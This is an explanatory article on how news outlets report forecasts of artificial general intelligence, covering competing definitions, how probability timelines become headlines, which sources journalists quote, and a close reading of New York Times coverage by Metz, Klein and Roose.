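# How the news media report forecasts of artificial general intelligence, and whose expertise they rely on

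## What is an AGI forecast, and who makes them in public?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. An AGI forecast is a claim about when such a system will exist, or how likely it is to exist by a given year. These forecasts used to interest a few computer scientists and futurists, but they are now ordinary news. Heads of AI companies give dates in interviews, professors dispute them, and small research groups publish probabilities that reporters turn into headlines. The dates can differ by decades. Most people encounter AGI forecasts only through the news, so their understanding of the forecasts depends heavily on whom journalists quote and how they present what those people said.

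Reported AGI forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology. They also differ because forecasters use "AGI" to mean different things, and because reporters pick different numbers from the same forecast.

### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" is imprecise, and the charter doesn't specify whether manual work counts or how much the system may cost to run. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. In April 2026, its chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeping AGI as the goal but not defining it.

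Large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to leave aside tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. This definition is much more demanding than the charter's, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as accounting.

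The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a spring 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at forecasting. It uses a third definition of AGI, a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

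Suppose a researcher expects AI to outdo strong professionals at nearly all desk work by 2030, but to cost twenty times a salary to run. The researcher expects the cost to fall below the panel's limit by 2033, and robots good enough to take over most paid work, including manual work, to arrive around 2040. The researcher doesn't expect the last jobs, such as rewiring an old house more cheaply than an electrician can, to be automatable until 2055. With these same views, the researcher can truthfully date AGI to 2033 on the panel's definition, 2040 on OpenAI's and 2055 for HLMI. OpenAI's charter would even allow 2030, if desk work counts as most of the economy's value.

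The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts for several milestones side by side, including two that a headline writer could call AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

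How a question is worded can shift a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of respondents when machines could do all tasks, and another when machines could do all occupations. The forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing, and the researchers could not explain the gap. The occupations group had just thought through particular jobs, which may have made them more cautious.

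Forecasters may also be predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will have effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. But definitions do not explain all the disagreement, because the RAND team also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

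By autumn 2026, part of the argument had moved from when AGI will come to whether it is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, and the field has no generally accepted test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who disagree by years about when AI reaches AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one would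 learn far better from far less text. If a news story quotes either man without his definition, readers can't tell what he means by AGI.

### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Forecasters call their view of when AGI will arrive a timeline, which is properly a set of probabilities spread over many years. A hypothetical forecaster, using a fixed definition of AGI, might give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2070. These figures are cumulative, so the forecaster puts 10% of the probability before the end of 2028, another 40% in the following decade, and 40% more between 2038 and 2070. The remaining 10% covers later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The median is 2038, the year at the 50% mark. This forecaster would give AGI only a few per cent chance of arriving in 2038 itself, though readers can easily mistake the median for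 the year in which the forecaster expects it to arrive.

Each number makes its own headline:

- 10% by 2028: "Human-level AI could arrive within two years, forecaster warns"
- 50% by 2038: "Even odds of human-level AI by 2038"
- 90% by 2070: "Human-level AI all but certain by 2070", or, with the remaining 10% in mind, "Human-level AI may be more than 40 years off"

Nobody has misquoted the forecaster, but the forecaster will seem like an alarmist to readers who see only the 2028 headline and a sceptic to those who see only the last one.

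Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", a line that Sarma and colleagues cite. "As early as" marks the early end of a range. If a reporter compares that date with a professor's median estimate, the two forecasters may seem to disagree even when the probabilities they give to different dates are quite close.

If 2028 ends without AGI, that will not prove the invented forecaster wrong, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance. Ruling out the years that have passed will move their median perhaps two to four years later, even if their view of the technology has not changed. A newspaper could easily report this as a retreat. Forecasters also change their minds, and can do so quickly. In the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median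 for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

Survey researchers build forecast curves from a few points. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The combined curve for HLMI reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so reporters can put either year in a headline, much as they could with the invented forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle answer among its panellists. Reporters call both results a "median forecast", although the two methods can produce different years from the same answers.

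Conditions also tend to be left out. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, but "Experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the assumption. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, with even odds some years later.

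*AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story about one path to very powerful AI, but many readers took its title for a prediction. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story's overall timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. The story was meant to be as plausible as that much detail allows, even if any particular version is unlikely. Reporting it as "Researchers predict AGI in 2027" would present one author's median as the finding of a whole field.

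### Who makes the forecasts

Journalists draw mainly on three groups of people: company leaders, academic researchers and independent forecasters. They differ most in what they can see.

Company leaders such as Altman, Amodei and Huang run firms that build AI models or the chips behind them. Those whose firms build models know what their unreleased systems can do, how their own staff use them and what the company plans to spend, which gives them a large advantage over outsiders. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed within days of Brockman's remarks that an internal model stronger than Astra had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outsiders had been debating a system that OpenAI had already surpassed. Company leaders also have products to sell and money to raise, which makes their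 forecasts harder to take at face value.

AI companies occasionally give outsiders access to internal information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic to learn how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

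Academic researchers work mainly from published papers and from models that anyone can use. They include computer scientists, but also cognitive scientists, philosophers, economists and historians, who know things about minds, labour markets or earlier technologies that an AI engineer may not. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, set out ten demanding tasks with Miles Brundage and proposed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Technical knowledge does not make anyone a good forecaster, and Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over AGI depend largely on beliefs about history and technological change: whether intelligence needs a biological body, what span of years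 a prediction can sensibly cover, and whether progress will keep its present course. If they are right, journalists have as much reason to quote a historian of technology as a machine-learning professor, at least on those points.

Independent forecasters publish dated probabilities and don't work for the companies that build the most advanced models. They use explicit methods and usually show their working, so others can check it and score the forecasts later. They mostly lack inside information, and the METR report showed how much that can matter. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The report was the biggest single reason they moved their predicted dates earlier.

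People move between these groups, and some belong to more than one. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he became an independent forecaster, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 called him a former OpenAI researcher in the headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton did much of his pioneering work at the University of Toronto, joined Google in 2013 and left in May 2023 over fears about AI's future. A reporter can accurately call him a professor, a Nobel laureate or a former Google researcher, and each label gives readers a different idea of what he knows and what he stands to gain.

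Forecasters within each group also disagree. In the same month that Amodei wrote of 2026, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. Of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 56% thought they disagreed at least moderately with the typical colleague about when HLMI would come. Among the independents, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, on the same condition as the experts, for something fairly close to what the AI Futures Project thinks may well arrive before 2028. The superforecasters answered in the spring, before the METR report, but one report seems unlikely to close a gap of two decades.

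### Framing and agenda-setting

A forecast reaches the public only after journalists decide to cover it and choose what the story is about. Media researchers call the effect of the first decision agenda-setting, meaning that news organisations influence which subjects people consider important by covering some of them often and prominently. They call the second framing, meaning that journalists signal to readers what kind of issue they are looking at by what they select and emphasise within a story.

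The invented forecaster's "50% by 2038" could appear on the business page as "AI shares climb as forecaster sees human-level machines by 2038". A science desk might prefer "Forecast of human-level AI by 2038 divides researchers". A third editor could run "Human-level AI may be 12 years away, and no one knows how to control it". The probability is the same in all three stories, but the reporter calls an investor for the first, a rival academic for the second, and a safety researcher for the third. Depending on the story, readers are then likely to ask how to profit, whom to believe, or who ought to step in.

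Real headlines show the same choices without being false. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) presents a dispute between OpenAI and "experts", although OpenAI employs many experts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, turns METR's findings about Anthropic into a story of danger, and its headline joins a measurement to a political demand. A week after METR published, the headline in 凤凰网 was instead about a forecaster who had changed his mind.

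Agenda-setting is harder to spot because it works partly by leaving things out. Fisher and Severini give an example from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by Hinton and many others. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was citing the warnings of "scientists and experts" as if they all agreed. Debate then centred on whether AGI would save or destroy humanity. Far less attention went to whether it would transform society at all, although that question logically comes first and experts are just as divided on it.

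## How has the New York Times covered predictions of AGI?

The New York Times printed forecasts of humanlike machines decades before anyone used the term AGI. In July 1958 it ran two stories on the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University. The first, on 8 July, reported that the US Navy expected the computer to one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy hoped to have a perceptron that could read and write in about a year. The second story, five days later, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The claims came from Rosenblatt and from the Navy, which was funding his research, and both had a stake in the machine's success.

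Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million. They extracted each paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which gave them about 8,000. Three paid crowd workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a fixed list, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI.

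The share of Times articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, when the field entered a slump known as an AI winter. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the study's thirty years, but the worries changed. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The worry that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, when the Times was reporting on an industry that had failed to deliver the machines it had promised.

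These figures are rough. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if even one of the three workers had ticked it, and when they checked the labels for military uses of AI, about one in five was wrong. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. More importantly, none of their categories recorded a predicted date for AGI or who predicted it. A reporter can be optimistic about AI and still think human-level machines are a century away, so the optimism they measured does not show that Times reporters expected AGI soon. The "lack of progress" category comes closest to recording such predictions, and it suggests that doubts in the newspaper's coverage changed with the industry's fortunes.

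### The case against AGI "anytime soon"

By 2025 the *Times* was directly covering predictions of when AGI would arrive, and its journalists disagreed. On 15 May it published "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", an interview by the opinion columnist Ross Douthat with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The next day it published "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon", by the technology reporter Cade Metz. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) put the two headlines side by side and called the articles "radically contrastive".

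Metz was answering company leaders such as Sam Altman, who thought AGI could arrive within a few years. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes his argument at length. Today's systems are neural networks that find patterns in data, he argued, and many scientists think AGI will require a new idea. Nobody can know when that idea will come, and it "could arrive tomorrow", but Metz wrote that the industry would still need years to develop it.

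Uncertainty about when the new idea will come is weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than it seems. If the idea could come tomorrow, that is a reason to spread one's probability over many years, including some early ones. AGI would be unlikely soon if it needs a new idea and developing that idea takes years. For the first claim, Metz cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that today's methods would lead to AGI. He stated the second without attributing it to anyone.

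The headline also gives no year or probability, so readers can't tell whether Metz and Altman were five years apart or fifty, and nobody can score the forecast afterwards. Metz wrote that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion", because scientists cannot agree on how to define human intelligence. That is a fair objection to claims that AGI has arrived, but it applies equally to a headline claim that AGI is unlikely, unless the writer first settles on a definition.

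Several of the people Metz quoted supported his doubts. The first of them in Slashdot's extracts is Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, who said today's technology "is not sufficient to get there" because it predicts the next likely word or pixel, which is very different from what people do. Metz introduced Frosst as a former Google researcher who had studied under the most revered AI researcher of the past half-century, meaning Geoffrey Hinton. The credentials are real, but Frosst also had a commercial interest. Cohere sells language models to businesses in competition with OpenAI, and since it isn't promising AGI, it does better if customers stop waiting for AGI. Hinton's prestige is also odd support for the argument, because he left Google over fears about AI's future.

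Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, said that a system better than humans in one way will not necessarily be better in others. This is a serious objection to inferring general intelligence from a few test scores. He added that there is no such thing as an "omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem", which is true, but the usual definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, don't require one. The last person cited in the extracts, Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, said AI needs living people to keep supplying it with original ideas. Pinker and Pasquinelli are reasonable people to ask what intelligence is. But "anytime soon" is a claim about speed, and it is less clear why either would know how quickly a laboratory can improve its models.

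Metz's own sentences carry more of the argument than these quotations do.

| Statement in the article | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Some technologists' speculations "are getting ahead of reality" | Metz |
| AGI needs an idea beyond today's neural networks | "Many scientists", Frosst and other sceptics |
| The industry would need years to develop such an idea | Metz |
| Claims of imminent AGI rest on "statistical extrapolations — and wishful thinking" | Metz |
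| Machines "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before" | Metz |
| Modelling the whole of the real world is well beyond today's machines | Metz |
| Today's systems are "very impressive gadgets" and not miracles | Pinker |

"Wishful thinking" is a judgement about why other people hold their beliefs. If Frosst had said it, readers could have weighed it against his position at Cohere. Coming from a reporter, it sounds like something the Times has established. The phrase also combines two different charges, that forecasters extend trend lines and that they believe what they want to believe. Readers have no way to check the second, whereas anyone can check the data and the line behind a forecast, even if it turns out wrong.

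There is a case for letting an experienced reporter write this way. Metz had covered the field for years, and most readers can't judge a technical dispute from a page of opposed quotations. But readers then depend on Metz to be right, or at least to say how sure he is. He states most of his claims about what machines can do without qualification, apart from an occasional "typically".

### Klein and Roose on the other side

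Two months before Metz's article, the opinion columnist Ezra Klein devoted an episode of his Times podcast to the opposite view. In "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and had been urging journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. Klein gave a shorter timeline, speaking of a technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame". The episode's title presents a forecast as something the government knows. Klein and Buchanan mostly discussed policy, such as export controls on chips, and largely took the arrival of AGI for granted.

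Gary Marcus replied the next day, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, that there was "almost zero chance" of AGI in two to three years. He objected to both Klein's journalism and his timeline.

Marcus pointed out that Klein had given little reason for his view beyond a good experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports, and repeated claims by people in industry and government that AGI was near. Marcus argued that AI companies need investors to believe AGI is imminent, and that they had persuaded many officials who lacked the technical background to judge. If he is right, the officials who spoke to Klein were repeating the companies' forecast rather than giving an independent one.

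Marcus then listed evidence that the episode had left out. News reports had described OpenAI's next large model as late and disappointing, and the company eventually released it as GPT-4.5, to mixed reviews. Remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested diminishing returns from simply building bigger models, and he had acknowledged that AI had so far done little for economic growth. Researchers had found that models that did well on analogy puzzles often failed on slightly altered versions. Marcus also thought the episode should have covered research into other approaches, because the policies under discussion made sense only if language models were the right path.

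His case about the date rested on four abilities that he had called essential in a book of 2001:

- applying an abstract rule to cases unlike those in training
- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up
- understanding complex sentences

He wrote that nobody had found a principled solution to any of the four problems in a quarter of a century, citing a recent model that still failed at multiplying very long numbers. He said the problems might be solved all at once or slowly, one after another, or AGI might be impossible. He thought the slow path was by far the most plausible.

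One of Marcus's criticisms proved weaker. Late in the episode, Buchanan had called for "intellectual humility", which Marcus praised as gentle resistance to Klein's certainty about when AGI would come. Klein wrote to him that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what governments should do, not about timing. Marcus granted that Klein might well be right and added the reply to his post.

The complaint about missing evidence is valid regardless of when AGI arrives, because listeners who are told that something will probably happen within three years ought to hear the main reasons for doubting it. Klein's window runs until March 2028, and Marcus was as certain that AGI would not arrive by then as Klein was that it would. Klein's views had changed a lot. Two years earlier, around the time Marcus was a guest on the show, Klein had called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly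 hollow".

Kevin Roose, a Times technology columnist, made a more careful prediction. In a March 2025 column he wrote that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year". Elmer-DeWitt, in *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence*, picked out this sentence as the heart of the column. It is a forecast about what companies will say, and it came true in September 2026, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman made his claim about AGI, whether or not he was right. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks AGI predictions, nevertheless lists the column in its entry *Kevin Roose* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026. Roose gave grounds for this reading when he added that people should prepare now even if AGI came in 2036, a decade later than he expected.

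In April 2025 Roose also reported on *AI 2027*, under the headline "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027. According to a summary posted with the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *AI 2027*, the steps come so close together because each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions. Roose also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast had no grounding in scientific evidence. Unlike Klein's listeners, readers of the article got both a specific forecast and a specialist who rejected it.

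In September 2025 the Times published an essay by Marcus arguing that the excitement about imminent superintelligence was fading. This time the other camp objected. In *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay highly misleading to a typical Times reader. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a small step beyond the company's previous ones, but argued that it was in line with the trend and far better than GPT-4, and that one disappointing release from one company could not show that AGI was many years off. Complaints from both camps do not necessarily mean that the paper was being fair, since both pieces could have been one-sided and both complaints accurate.

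### Balance across a paper and within an article

The Times's coverage in spring 2025 looks balanced as a whole. There was a sceptical news article, a podcast that assumed AGI was close, a column that argued for preparing, a report that presented a dramatic scenario along with a dissenter's view, and an interview with the scenario's lead author. But people don't read everything a newspaper publishes. They follow a link or subscribe to a podcast, and may never see what the same paper published a day later. Even the laboratory member who noticed the clash of headlines seems to have had help, because their post thanks someone named Mike, apparently for sending Metz's article.

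Someone who saw only Metz's piece would have been told that AGI was unlikely soon and that those who disagreed were extrapolating and hoping, while someone who heard only Klein would have been told that the government knew it was coming. Neither would have known that the paper had also published the other view. Publishing both does not give balanced coverage to people who see only one, and a correction in another section of the paper would not reach them.

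Reading both articles is better than reading one, but they give opposite impressions and no way to weigh one against the other, so a reader may conclude that nobody knows anything. But the writers' positions were closer than their headlines suggested. Metz accepted that the missing idea could arrive at any time, and Roose accepted that AGI might not come until 2036. A reader who believed every word of Metz's article could still agree with Roose that governments should start preparing, since a risk can deserve preparation without being likely in the next few years.

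Readers could not tell from Metz's "unlikely anytime soon" and Klein's "knows" how much the two men disagreed. Numerical forecasts would have made this clear. If Metz had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at, hypothetically, 10% and Klein had put it at 70%, readers would have known that the two differed greatly about the next five years, and could have asked each what evidence would change his mind. They would also have seen that even a 10% chance of something so disruptive should not be ignored.

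Readers could tell little about how one-sided an article on AGI would be from whether it ran as news or opinion. Metz, a reporter, argued a case in his own voice, although many people expect reporters to attribute claims to others. Roose, a columnist, included one of the stronger objections to the forecast he was describing.

### The May 2025 article against later results

Eighteen months of progress have tested several of Metz's statements about what machines can and can't do, including that they struggle with challenges that do not look like what has happened in the past. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, tests roughly this. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2*, published in the same month as Metz's article, that OpenAI's o3 scored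 3%. A commenter under Slashdot's post also cited the test, giving scores of 4% for the best models and 100% for a human panel. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Metz's statement no longer holds for unfamiliar puzzles, but it may still hold for the wider world he had in mind. He had contrasted a real world "bounded only by the laws of physics" with Go, a board game with a small set of rules, at which Google's AlphaGo beat the best humans. A coloured grid is much closer to Go than to a building site or a hospital ward, because it has a few clear elements and one correct answer.

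Metz also wrote that humans can dream up ideas the world has never seen, while machines typically repeat or enhance what they have already seen. This claim was open to challenge even then, because AlphaEvolve, a Google system announced that same week, had found faster ways of doing certain matrix calculations. Slashdot commenters were soon arguing about the system. One called a single invention a poor return on the enormous sums invested in AI, and another replied that almost no humans make discoveries either.

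According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for nearly three decades. The Chinese science journalist 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explained the puzzle behind it with a row of switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that there is none. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could escape this exponential growth, but the models found one that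 does.

This result bears on Metz's sentence. AI models learn from text that includes many papers assuming the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated this text would have repeated the hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

More followed in November. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and then a proof of the conjecture VP≠VNP. The second conjecture concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s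 that this is impossible for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, and so must eventually exceed every fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with the smaller exponent 5/4. The difference suggests that the two models weren't retrieving the same existing argument, since they would then presumably have arrived at the same bound.

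A defender of Metz could point to the words "typically" and "enhance", since most of what language models produce is still routine and any proof builds on techniques that somebody has used before. But most human writing is routine too, and mathematicians also build on earlier work. If overturning a hypothesis from 1999 counts as enhancing what one has seen, the sentence no longer distinguishes humans from machines, which was its purpose in the article.

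Marcus's reply to Klein has a similar problem. He wrote that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks, but that matching the originality of the best human scientists within a few years was "Not going to happen". AI did so in parts of mathematics in less than two years. He may still be right about science in general, where researchers must run experiments and work with messy data.

Metz's dismissal of "statistical extrapolations" has also held up poorly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited a March 2025 article in which he had extended the trends of the time to the end of 2026. His projections turned out to be too low, whereas Metz had warned that such extrapolations would be too high. Todd was assessing his own forecast, and he had argued in the earlier article for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is hardly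 neutral. But an author who wanted to flatter his old forecast would have little reason to conclude that its numbers were wrong.

None of this proves that AGI has arrived or shows when it will. Pinker's remark that a system can be better than humans in one way and not in others has held up best in the article. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line, and OpenAI used the proof-checking program Lean to confirm its refutation. The work in few other jobs can be checked this way. Even within mathematics, the AI's ability was uneven. According to 许, Impagliazzo told reporters that the first version OpenAI sent was completely unreadable, so a team of outside experts led by Ryan Williams of MIT wrote a clearer one before the release. A human mathematician who could make such a discovery could normally also explain it to a colleague.

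Metz's central claim, that AGI needs a new idea, is harder to test. Todd attributes the progress since early 2025 to four things that companies were already doing then:

- training models on more data
- training them by trial and error
- giving them longer to think
- building software that lets them act on their own

Metz's scientists were wrong if these methods are enough to reach AGI, but they may have been right if AI stalls short of it. If someone gets there with a fifth method, people will argue about whether it was a new idea or an improvement on an old one. Metz did not specify what would count as new, so people could defend his claim after almost any outcome.

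The Times reported the October refutation under the headline "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science". This contrasts strikingly with "very impressive gadgets", but the story was about a mathematical result, and one such headline doesn't establish that the paper has changed its view of when AGI will come. By November, forecast dates were back in the headlines elsewhere. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by the military news site Defense One, said that "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". It attributed this to "experts", a word that a sceptical editor could also have used for Frosst and Pinker.

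## Across the press, who gets quoted about AI's future, and how does that change the story?

One article by Cade Metz cannot show whether journalists usually build AI stories around people with something to sell. Researchers study this through content analysis, in which they answer the same questions about each article in a large set and count the answers. Most of this research covers AI in general, with little on AGI forecasts, but it shows whom reporters call when they write about where the technology is heading.

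### Executives and a few famous professors

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on a company's product, announcement or initiative. People from industry made up 33% of the different sources, and academics about 17%. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

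When a company announces a product, it chooses the subject of the story, so even a professor the reporter calls will be commenting on that product. For problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution, and they rarely mentioned that experts disagreed about AI's effects.

The Reuters Institute's follow-up study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), examined which academics appear in the news. It took the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, and counted how often 114 major outlets had mentioned each since 1980. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half received none. Scholars with more academic citations did not get noticeably more coverage, but scholars with industry ties did. They made up 16% of the group and had 18% of the academic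 citations, but received about 65% of the news mentions.

A story that quotes "a professor" may therefore be quoting someone on a technology company's payroll. Company press offices promote their own researchers, but companies also hire academics who are already well known, so it isn't clear whether the job or the fame came first. British technology journalists told researchers that they quote the same people because, on deadline, they go back to sources who answer quickly and speak well. Some also admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories. Readers who see the same few professors quoted in ten newspapers could easily assume that they represent the whole field.

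### Sources and tone in three American newspapers

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined how an article's sources relate to its tone. They studied 208 articles published in the Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Each was listed under AI in a news database and dealt with AI in its headline or first paragraph. The period ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the sample does not cover the boom that followed.

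Three graduate students answered 40 questions about each article, including whether it mentioned benefits of AI, costs of AI or both, and which dominated. "Costs" included risks and technical failings as well as harm. A possible benefit counted the same as a certain one, unless the article called it unlikely, so "AI may one day cure cancer" and "AI has halved the time it takes to read a scan" would both count as benefits. The researchers compared the students' answers on part of the sample to check that they applied the rules in the same way. Agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

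The coders also noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. A university researcher describing her own system counted as having a stake, just like the head of a start-up, because both want the system to succeed and may be looking for money.

| Group of articles | Number | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
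| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Only invested sources | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| No invested sources | 41 | 71% | 12% |

In the remaining articles, neither costs nor benefits dominated. Across the whole sample, benefits led costs by 46% to 37%, but only because of the Journal. In the other two papers combined, costs led by 46% to 34%. The papers also raised different concerns. The Post wrote more than the Times about ethics, regulation and the power of AI companies, while the Times wrote more than either of the others about what AI could not do. Metz's article on AGI three years later also emphasized what AI could not do.

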